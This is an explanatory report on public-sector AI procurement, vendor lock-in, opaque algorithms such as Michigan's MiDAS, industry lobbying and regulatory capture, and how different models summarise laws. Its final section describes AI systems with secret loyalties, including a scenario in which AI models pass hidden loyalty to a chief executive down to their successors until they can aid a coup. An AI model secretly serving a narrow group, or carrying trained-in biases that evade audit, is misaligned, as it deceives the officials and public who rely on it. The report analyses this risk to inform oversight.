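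The government also had more leverage than Anthropic. It could threaten Anthropic's other customers, and the company told the court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. Few public bodies have that power. A city government that fell out with its AI supplier would have to pay for the switch, could not threaten the supplier's other customers, and might not be able to inspect the system it was replacing.

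### New terms for buying AI

After the dispute, the government mainly wanted to stop suppliers from limiting how it uses AI. In March 2026 GSA published a draft contract clause that would require AI companies to license their products for any lawful government purpose. Hegseth had ordered much the same term for the military in January, and the clause would extend it to civilian agencies.

Such a term gives an agency more freedom to use a product but doesn't make the supplier easier to replace. In the invented example, A's supplier never refuses a request but can still charge almost twice as much as its rival.

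In April 2025, before the dispute, the White House budget office told civilian agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, for example by making sure they can take their data to another supplier. That guidance doesn't cover national security systems such as Maven. Michael's remedy for the Pentagon is to keep several models available, which works best if staff regularly use more than one.

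Goodwin and Salem want Congress to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. Congress could forbid contractors to supply AI for either use, or make the Pentagon certify that it doesn't use AI for them. They cite a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 that restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies, after which officials wrote detailed rules with public comment. Their proposal would take the decision away from both Amodei and Hegseth, though a Congress that shared Hegseth's view could permit both uses.

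In the longer run they want career civil servants to design and build the AI tools the government needs, without depending on private companies' models. But training a leading model costs far more than most agencies could afford. A small team that could test rival models and keep the agency's tools working with at least two of them would be much cheaper. In the invented example, leaving A would be worthwhile if the team saved the agency just $1 million in rebuilding costs.

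## State and local agencies that cannot inspect the AI they buy

The Pentagon tested each new Claude model before using it, but a county benefits office or a town council seldom has anyone who could run such tests. It may still buy a system that flags benefit claims as fraudulent or summarises a social worker's assessment, and most of what it knows about the system comes from the supplier.

### One purchase, from tender to use

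Suppose a US county wants software that checks food aid applications for signs of fraud. It could invite bids, use an emergency exemption, or order from a catalogue whose terms one state has negotiated for many. In *Outsourced & Automated*, a report for the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Fergusson (2023) found that officials in at least 42 states had agreed to buy AI through such catalogues. Ordering this way saves months, but the county gets a contract written for buyers in general and has little chance to ask how the system would treat its own residents.

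If the county invites bids instead, the winning vendor will describe what the software does and how much staff time it saves. The contract may label the scoring method a trade secret. Sometimes the agency has the documents but keeps them from the public. When EPIC asked Illinois for records on a system for detecting unemployment fraud, the state withheld several as "proprietary and confidential". In other cases the vendor never discloses the method, so even the officials who rely on a score can't explain it.

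This happened with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his COMPAS score, and the vendor, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016 because the judge had relied on other factors too. In opposing his petition to the US Supreme Court, the federal government's lawyers wrote that it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", and Fergusson points out that Wisconsin didn't know either.

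The vendor may also keep the software on its own computers and sell only the results. The housing authority in Washington, D.C. pays a company called RentGrow a fee for each report on a would-be tenant. The authority cannot directly examine how RentGrow produces the reports and has no easy way to investigate possible faults in them.

Once the county's fraud software is running, this is what the county may still not know:

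| Question | Who knows the answer | Why the county may not |
|---|---|---|
| Which past claims did the system learn from? | The vendor | Trade-secret clause or vague answers |
| What did the general-purpose model underneath it learn from? | The company that made that model | The vendor may not know either |
| How does it turn a claim into a score? | The vendor | Trade-secret clause, or the software runs elsewhere |
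| Has it changed since the county tested it? | The vendor | The contract doesn't require notice of updates |
| How often does it flag honest people? | Nobody, until someone checks | No staff time set aside for checking |

The county can answer the last question without the vendor's help. It can pick a hundred flagged claims at random, have caseworkers look into them, and count the honest ones.

### What 39 vendors disclosed

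Some governments have tried to fill these gaps by asking vendors a standard set of questions. In 2023 a group of US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members. The coalition wrote a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and safeguards, and keeps a public register of completed FactSheets.

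*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers on a scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive). The team also spent over 20 hours interviewing nine people from vendors and ten officials.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting top marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark and 10 the middle one, leaving only seven with a substantive answer. One vendor wrote that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed.

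Twenty-one of the 39 gave no performance results, although 18 of these named a measure they might have used. Others gave figures that a buyer can't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on publicly available data, which would have made products easier to compare.

A claim of 90 percent accuracy can mislead even when it is true. Suppose the county receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and its software correctly classifies 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 90 percent of the honest ones. It catches 180 frauds but also flags 980 honest people, so about 84 percent of the people it flags are innocent. A program that never flagged anybody would be right 98 percent of the time. The county therefore needs to know how often the software misses fraud and how often it flags honest people, on claims similar to its own.

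Vendors told the researchers they withheld information because anything they send to a public body may become public under open-records laws, and competitors could then read it. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". Others couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and knew nothing about its training data.

Kuehnert and colleagues scored how much information each answer contained but couldn't check whether it was true, so a detailed false answer might have scored well. A vague answer doesn't prove that a vendor is hiding bad results, because a firm with five employees, for example, may never have run a proper test.

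### What officials did with the answers

The coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, and leaves each government to judge the content. Officials wanted different things from a FactSheet. A finance specialist in a small city had no interest in the technology and asked only, "how does it solve the problem?" A manager in a larger city worried that AI puts women and people of colour at greater risk, and so was always thinking about training data.

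The answers rarely settled such questions, so agencies often relied on outside certificates, such as those for information security. These certificates show that a company has orderly procedures, but a company with good security can still sell a fraud detector that works poorly.

The FactSheets were more useful for starting a conversation. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to treat the question as a trap, and the two sides then improved the system together. Another vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. But many officials lack the time or technical knowledge to ask, and the vendor doesn't have to reply.

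Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, trial runs and testing. They partnered with the coalition's leaders on the study, so they had little reason to make its best-known tool look weak.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency paid Fast Enterprises $47 million to build and operate a system called MiDAS. MiDAS compared claims with other records and could decide that a claimant had committed fraud without any official looking at the case.

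Fergusson describes several errors in MiDAS. It flagged an application as fraud if the applicant left a field empty, and it used people's total income where it should have used individual paychecks. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and correctly reports no earnings for the other eight weeks. If a program spreads the $5,200 evenly over all 13 weeks, she seems to have hidden $400 of earnings in each week she claimed benefits.

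People who disputed a finding received a questionnaire with answers already filled in, and those answers led MiDAS to flag them again. Many others missed the notices, which went to online accounts they had stopped using. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. The state falsely accused more than 40,000 people through MiDAS.

Each of them could tell the accusation was wrong, but might have taken it for a single clerical mistake. Lawyers who defended many claimants, including those at a University of Michigan law clinic, were better placed to see the pattern. In April 2015 several claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings that August, after almost two years, and later settled the case. When it reviewed about 22,000 of the automatic findings, it concluded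 that 93 percent were wrong.

The agency could have discovered this much earlier, without reading any code, by checking a random sample of ten findings against pay records and making a few phone calls. About nine of the ten would have been wrong. Its contract with Fast Enterprises included a right to audit only finances, data privacy and security, so MiDAS could have passed a privacy audit while accusing thousands of innocent people.

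Both the agency and the vendor could have corrected the errors. Officials could have required a human decision in every case and cancelled penalties at any time. The vendor, Fast Enterprises, would have had to make any changes to the software.

In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to people it had wrongly accused, and to replace MiDAS with a Deloitte system for $78 million. Deloitte has to deposit its source code with an independent escrow agent, who can check at the state's request that the code matches the software in use. Fergusson considers this a better kind of audit clause. The clause would help an expert trace an error that somebody had already noticed, but a match between the code and the software doesn't show that the software's decisions are right.

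### British councils and their suppliers

Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists in Britain between June and August 2025 for *Fault Lines* (2026). They asked how local councils use AI, particularly in services for children with special educational needs, where the law requires decisions to fit the individual child.

The participants thought councils had little bargaining power. One said they were "sort of at the mercy of vendors", who listen to requests for changes but may not act on them in good time. Another described a market with "a very small number of specialist providers" that want to add their own AI to their products and charge councils for it. If a council already keeps its case files in such a product, the cost of switching makes it hard to turn down the AI.

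Staff can still catch some mistakes without knowing how a tool works. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and when she read the summary she noticed that it said something completely different. Had she missed the error, a participant said, the person assessed might not have received the right care plan. But employees need enough time to compare summaries with the originals, and councils buy such tools largely to save time.

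Lyu and colleagues also cite Microsoft's market share as evidence of its power. They report that it has won more than £1 billion in public AI contracts since 2018, "far exceeding the rest of the market combined". The amount, which comes from a tracker run by the data company Tussell, is right, but the comparison is wrong. Shortly before they consulted the tracker, *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reported the total for all suppliers, which puts Microsoft's share at about 30 percent. *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) puts the total at £5.2 billion by November 2026, and Microsoft's £1.03 billion was about a fifth of that.

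Almost all of Microsoft's total comes from one contract, which the national weather service signed in 2021 for a supercomputer, so the total doesn't measure how much councils depend on Microsoft. Piggott finds AI contracts by searching their titles and descriptions for keywords, so he could miss an assistant that a council gets with an ordinary office software licence. Councils may therefore depend on Microsoft more than the tracker shows. The interviews are better evidence of the councils' position, although the researchers call them illustrative rather than representative.

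### What has changed since EPIC's count

For his 2023 report, Fergusson sent records requests in 27 US states and searched contract databases in all 50. He found 621 contracts for AI, which he defined broadly enough to include simple programs that follow fixed rules. In his summary of the report, he says agencies signed most of these contracts without a competitive process.

His dollar figures are much rougher. Some catalogue contracts had no total price, so he estimated a maximum by assuming that every participating state bought everything on offer. The summary lists Deloitte's income as about $193 million from 16 state contracts, while the full report gives over $410 million from at least eight states during the pandemic alone.

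Agencies seem to have bought a lot more AI since then, though part of the increase may come from a different way of counting. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has identified over 1,000 AI contracts in California, Utah and Florida alone. It warns that agencies may buy AI without asking about tests for bias or access to training data.

The law has changed less evenly. Since 2024, Connecticut has required its state agencies to assess AI systems for unlawful discrimination before using them. California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 892* (California Legislature, 2024), which would have created standards for buying automated decision systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. EPIC was still arguing for stronger contract terms in September 2026, when *Protecting Privacy Through Stronger Procurement Policy* (Forbes, 2026) argued that Maine could lead the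 way. In Britain, central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in important decisions, but councils can choose whether to do so.

### Remedies and the staff to use them

Michigan's experience shows why an audit clause must say what will be audited. Fergusson wants contracts to provide for tests of the system's results and training data, repeated while the system is in use. The tests need repeating because the vendor may replace the model after the first one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that US federal agencies have a file on each AI system that records its purpose, tests and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to complete a new legal procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. States could put the first two ideas in their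 contracts without waiting for the courts.

Portability means an agency can move its data and work to another supplier. Arizona came close to this with its benefits platform, Health-e-Arizona Plus. The state developed the platform and hires Accenture to maintain it. The contract requires the system to run on the state's own cloud service, and Accenture must also support training for state staff. If Arizona replaces Accenture, it keeps the platform and the people who know how to use it.

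A public body can also build the whole system itself. Oregon has run its long-term care services on its own software since 1995. Some British councils have built small tools for particular children's needs, and participants in a study by Lyu and colleagues said these usually fit local work better than general products. Other participants suggested a national public AI system for all councils, but expected money to be short and some people to distrust an AI run by the government. An agency can also write its own software badly, and may be slower to admit its own mistakes than a contractor's.

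Most of these remedies need expert staff that agencies don't have. A right to inspect source code, for example, is of little use to an office where nobody can read it. A British government review found that only 2 percent of local public employees had a background in digital work or data, compared with 6 percent across the public sector. One of Lyu's participants said best practice was "only for councils with a certain amount of capacity". In the United States, both vendors and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies might not be able to interpret detailed technical answers if they got them.

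Agencies could split the cost of a thorough audit, which is the expensive part of inspecting an AI product. A vendor often sells much the same product to many agencies, so a coalition with 600 members could pay for one audit and share the results. Each member would still have to check how the product works on its own cases, because a system that does well on one county's claims may do badly on another's. Caseworkers can do this by reviewing a sample of cases, if their managers give them the time.

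### Mistakes and control

MiDAS harmed the public, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires intent. Nothing in Fergusson's account suggests that Fast Enterprises wanted false accusations or gained from them, and the penalties went to the state. The company had a lot of influence over decisions about unemployed people, but as far as the evidence shows, it didn't use that influence for its own purposes.

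A vendor can also profit from secrecy without controlling anything. A vendor that hides its product's poor performance to win a renewal is cheating its customer. The customer's decisions get worse, but the vendor doesn't choose what they are.

A bug and deliberate manipulation are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose the county's fraud vendor also investigates suspicious claims and charges $200 for each one. After a routine update, the software flags twice as many people, most of them honest. The update may contain a bug, or the vendor may have lowered the threshold to sell more investigations. Sampling would reveal the false accusations in either case, but to learn the cause, the county would need the vendor's record of changes and the emails of the people who approved them. If someone had deliberately trained the model to behave this way, even the record of changes might not show it.

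## AI companies' influence on the rules that govern them

UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which also supplies AI to federal agencies, lobbied Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department between July and September 2026 about cybersecurity tests for advanced models and how the government should oversee AI safety. The government is buying from companies while it decides how to regulate them. Such lobbying is regulatory capture only if the industry deliberately shifts the rules away from the public interest.

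### Counting capture in news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who take jobs at regulated companies or own shares in them
- market influence, such as a dominant company setting standards for everyone
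- elusion of law, which ranges from self-serving readings of privacy law to bribery
- influence on research and public debate

Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles and noted every mechanism they saw, finding 249 instances. The most common group was influence on research and debate, followed by elusion of law, which mainly involved companies ignoring or stretching laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Sixteen articles included the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and 15 included complaints about red tape.

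These totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They drew 25 from a collection that experts in their own circle had compiled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. A count of news reports also favours events that journalists can see, such as copyright lawsuits, over private ones, such as a dinner with a senator.

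The two readers of each article often disagreed. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, before settling their differences by discussion. Some mechanisms are also part of ordinary politics. For example, a company that publicly complains about unfair rules counts as "playing victim" under this scheme, even if the complaint is justified.

Birhane and colleagues say they didn't measure how much capture occurs and can't tell from their results whether any mechanism changed a rule. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency, which their count can't support. Their list is more useful, because investigators can use it to decide where to look. Among ten cases of people moving between government and industry, they found four officials who held a stake in a company while in office. Anyone can check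 a claim like that against a register of interests.

### What experts thought in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts from government, universities and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. Interviews can bring out the private dinners that newspapers miss. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

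The experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems lawmakers discuss and which solutions they consider, in 15 interviews. For instance, if a company publishes a safety policy before any law exists, lawmakers may start from that policy when they write the law. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in 9. One example of the last was that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

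Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but they worried about the future, mainly that rules would be too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors. The experts also named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation, so they would have found it hard to agree on when a rule worked against the public interest.

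The seventeen interviews are a small sample and took place before the industry's large campaign groups existed. But both studies ranked influence over the debate above more direct pressure, even though one relied on newspapers and the other on people who had observed policymaking closely.

### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying. From July to September 2026, Nvidia, which makes AI chips, reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was the company's highest for a quarter. Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent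 $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter.

Older technology companies have spent this much for years. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, in the first quarter. That is more than one for every two members of Congress. These companies also lobby on taxes, app stores and many other issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

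The companies and their investors have put far more into elections through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, has $125 million from donors who include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation. A rival group, Public First Action, wants more government oversight and has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions on condition that the money not go towards elections.

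Leading the Future's advertisements are mostly about subjects other than AI regulation. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a strategy, copied from the cryptocurrency industry, of talking about whatever voters in a district care about. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

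The main donors' names are public, so this spending is much less hidden than the Guptas' payments, though part of it is harder to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies and that a watchdog group alleges this breaks the disclosure rules.

Sledge calculates from official records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who lost the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in June 2026. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading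 the Future mostly chose safe seats, where money can hardly change who wins but may earn the goodwill of someone almost certain to be in Congress.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after

Bores became a target because he had written the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, as a member of the state assembly. The legislature passed it in June 2025. That December, a committee funded by Leading the Future spent $118,350 in a week opposing his campaign for Congress. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* recounts that, shortly after the advertisements began, news came out that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version of the act. She signed it later that month, after lawmakers agreed to amend it.

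| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban, but developers must publish how they manage the risks |
| Highest fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
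| Oversight | State attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial services department |

Developers gained a good deal from these changes, which removed the only rule that could have kept a model off the market and cut the fines by 90 percent. The industry had also lobbied against the stricter text. The advertisements' effect is less clear, because they targeted voters in one congressional district and Hochul had to decide on the bill by the end of the year anyway.

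Hochul also had a respectable reason for the changes, because they brought the act close to a law California had passed that September and spared developers from following two different sets of rules. New York's law is still stricter in some respects. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, which is longer than New York allows. The RAISE Act is good evidence that the industry can influence the text of a law. Showing capture would also require evidence that Hochul gave way to the companies at the public's expense, and comparing the two versions of the act isn't enough to establish that.

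### Rival companies and lost fights

AI companies don't act as a single bloc. Anthropic has funded a campaign group that wants stricter rules, while OpenAI's president has funded a group that opposes it. The industry has also lost political fights. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that in 2025 supporters of a ban on state AI laws couldn't get even 50 Senate votes for it. In June 2026 the government used export controls to halt the launch of Anthropic's model Fable because of cybersecurity concerns, and the Federal Trade Commission has since demanded information about safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

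Policy researcher Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology firms have rarely lobbied in recent decades for expensive rules that small rivals can't afford, though this is how capture is usually described. He expects trouble instead from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens. A central AI regulator would give all of them one place to apply pressure. For example, they might ask it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work.

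Wei and colleagues' interviews partly support him. One economist thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when it already costs a billion dollars to train a model. But most of the experts feared weak rules, which can benefit every AI company. Companies could seek weak rules even if they have never asked for barriers against rivals. The public quarrel between companies doesn't rule this out either, since Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

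Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributes the lack of enforceable federal rules to AI companies' lobbying, though she concedes that the companies clearly lost the fight over state laws, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of a Financial Times report. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 fits her description. They promised internal controls and outside audits, and President Trump called the promise "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

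But weak rules could also have other causes. The Trump administration favoured light regulation on principle and feared losing a race with China, and Congress passes few laws on any subject. Kak's claim would be stronger with evidence that officials had planned binding rules and dropped them after hearing from the companies. The RAISE Act is closer to such evidence than the accord is, because an earlier text of the act was stricter.

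Ball's remedy is to let private bodies, licensed by the government, certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, so no single office would be worth capturing. But a company that can choose its certifier may look for a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, though Wei and colleagues warn that companies can capture private auditors and standards bodies in much the same way as public ones.

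### Regulators who need the companies

Ball agrees with his critics that regulators in a complex technical field find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same problem among lawmakers, who know they lack expertise and so ask the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. One of Wei's experts recalled a congressional hearing at which former senior officials spoke for a cryptocurrency exchange. They mixed helpful information with points that suited the company, and a listener without expertise can't easily separate the two.

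*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies dominate the evidence that agencies receive, as one might expect if they control what regulators know. Federal agencies usually invite written comments from the public when they plan a rule or want advice. The study collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and campaign groups cited significantly more research and law.

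This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, and Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how companies capture information. But a citation count doesn't show which comments officials believed. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An AI company may have test results that nobody else can produce, and it can also explain them in private meetings, which a citation count doesn't cover.

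One of Wei's experts said that technology companies had broken rules for as long as ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening, and gave the example of Facebook housing advertisements that targeted people by race. A government can correct this by hiring people who understand the technology. Ball notes that the British and American AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, have by most accounts recruited able experts despite public-sector pay.

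Dependence on a company's products is a separate problem from dependence on its knowledge. In PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, described the government as both "a gigantic potential customer" and a public validator of new technology. An official who has told thousands of staff to use a product may not want to announce that it is unsafe.

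Suppose a consumer protection office uses one company's model to sort 10,000 complaints a month about AI products, and its staff could sort only 2,000 without it. If the office orders the company to withdraw the model for three months, 24,000 complaints will go unsorted. The office may accept a promise of improvement instead, even if nobody from the company has asked for leniency. If a second supplier's model were ready to use, the office could order the withdrawal and avoid most of the backlog. Doing without AI altogether would be difficult, because Ball is probably right that regulators will need AI to supervise AI.

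The halt to Fable came before the Pentagon had finished replacing Claude, which shows that a government can say no to a supplier it still uses. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and officials might be gentler with a supplier they like. The studies by Birhane, Wei and Tran didn't test whether agencies go easier on companies whose tools they use. A researcher could start with the lists of AI uses that federal agencies publish, and compare how an agency treated a company before and after the agency began to rely on that company's model.

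## Influence built into the models that agencies use

When a regulator uses a company's model to summarise complaints or public comments, its officials no longer read everything themselves and base their decisions on the summaries. If the model regularly leaves out one kind of fact, officials will regularly miss it, whether or not anybody intended the omission. Congress's audit office, GAO, says federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and Quartz lists analysing audit reports among the Justice Department's uses of ChatGPT.

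*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agency that changes vendors may also change what its system "notices, downplays, or misses". The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok about a Biden-era rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI. All three described it as a national security document. When the team gave them a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

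### Six models and five laws

The article draws on a larger study led from Harvard Kennedy School, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models the same instructions and the same five texts: the European Union's Digital Markets Act, an executive order on exporting American AI, the AI part of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, Colorado's AI Act, and California's 2025 safety law for AI developers.

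The models scored each text from 0 to 100 on 31 items, such as testing requirements or export controls. A score of 25 meant a weak or symbolic mention, and 50 meant moderate, explicit coverage. The team combined the items into five subject areas, weighting some more heavily than others.

All six models gave their highest score to the same area for every text. They disagreed much more about what else a text covered, especially for the defence act:

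| Model | National security | Safety | Industrial policy | Civil and human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 46 | 28 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 44 | 38 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 55 | 48 | 19 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 59 | 19 | 24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 39 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 44 | 34 | 19 |

An official relying on Grok's scores would conclude that the act has little to do with safety, while one relying on Gemini's would conclude that safety is among its main subjects. The models didn't always differ this much. For Colorado's act, all six scored national security, industrial policy and antitrust between 0 and 9.

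It is harder to say which model was right. Carvão and colleagues compared the six with their own scoring method, which measures how closely passages in a text resemble a description of each item. This method spread its scores more evenly, and they concluded that the commercial models tend to concentrate on a text's most prominent theme. But it also gave Colorado's act, which addresses algorithmic discrimination, a higher antitrust score (53.8) than the Digital Markets Act (50.3), which is meant to limit the power of large platforms. A commercial model that gave Colorado's act a zero for antitrust was probably more accurate. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects topics and doesn't identify a provision's legal effect.

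The article also goes further than the paper's scores when it says that Grok puts more than 70 percent of its weight on a single area per bill. The paper gives Grok's scores for only five texts, and Grok passes 70 percent on just one of them, the California law (67.5 of 83.75 points). On two of the others, Claude's scores are more concentrated than Grok's. The team also tested a larger collection of 883 documents, but the paper reports those results for only two of the six commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi.

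The study used one wording of the instructions, and answers can vary with the wording or from one attempt to the next. An agency could find out how much of the difference comes from the vendor by giving each model the same text ten times. It would have to repeat the test after every update, which is why Carvão and colleagues want agencies to record the version and the instructions they used.

Models can also differ in what they recommend. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that an older Llama model tended to recommend more escalatory responses to foreign crises than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Neither this benchmark nor the Harvard study tested whether officials who used different models made different decisions.

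### How small differences add up

Even a small difference between AI assistants can matter. In an invented example, an inspectorate receives 20,000 letters a year about care homes, and 2,000 of them mention a danger to residents. Assistant A includes the danger in its summary 95 percent of the time, and assistant B 92 percent. Inspectors miss 100 warnings a year with A (2,000 × 0.05) and 160 with B (2,000 × 0.08). If the inspectorate switches from A to B, it will miss 300 more warnings over a five-year contract.

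The inspectors would be unlikely to notice. An inspector who handles 200 letters a year gets about 20 with a warning, of which A would miss one and B one or two. Checking a small sample wouldn't help much either. Checking ten cases would have exposed Michigan's false fraud findings, but here even a sample of 100 warnings would show only about 5 misses for A and 8 for B, a gap that chance often produces. With 1,000 warnings, the figures would be about 50 and 80, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

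It also matters which warnings B misses. If its 60 extra misses are spread across all care homes, no owner gains much. But if they all concern one chain, which is the subject of 150 warnings a year, inspectors would miss about 68 of those warnings, or 45 percent. B's overall success rate would still be 92 percent, so a general accuracy test would show nothing unusual. An auditor who suspected this chain would need to test the two models on only 20 warnings about it, because B would miss about nine and A about one.

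Even this pattern could be accidental. The chain's residents might write in a language that B handles badly, for example.

### Secret loyalties

Somebody could also create such a pattern on purpose. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe AI systems with secret loyalties, which would advance the interests of one person or a small group while appearing to serve the law and the public. "Loyalty" here refers to the system's behavior, which would be dangerous whether or not the system has feelings.

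No case of a secret loyalty in a model used by a government is publicly known. The closest public case came in February 2025, when users of the consumer chatbot Grok found that its written instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk's company xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. Users could find the line because it was in plain English and Grok would repeat it when asked. A preference that comes from training is spread across the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so nobody can simply read it.

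Davidson and his co-authors think government officials or foreign adversaries might introduce a secret loyalty, but they consider the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk. A chief executive can give orders to the people who train the model, whereas a foreign intruder has to break in and avoid discovery.

A loyalty could spread because AI companies use existing models to help build new ones. Models write code, produce training examples and judge other models' answers. In the scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive orders obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation makes its successors loyal too, until loyal systems are working in the army and can carry out a coup. This chain could break at any step, for instance if a new team checks the training data or the loyalty fades with further training.

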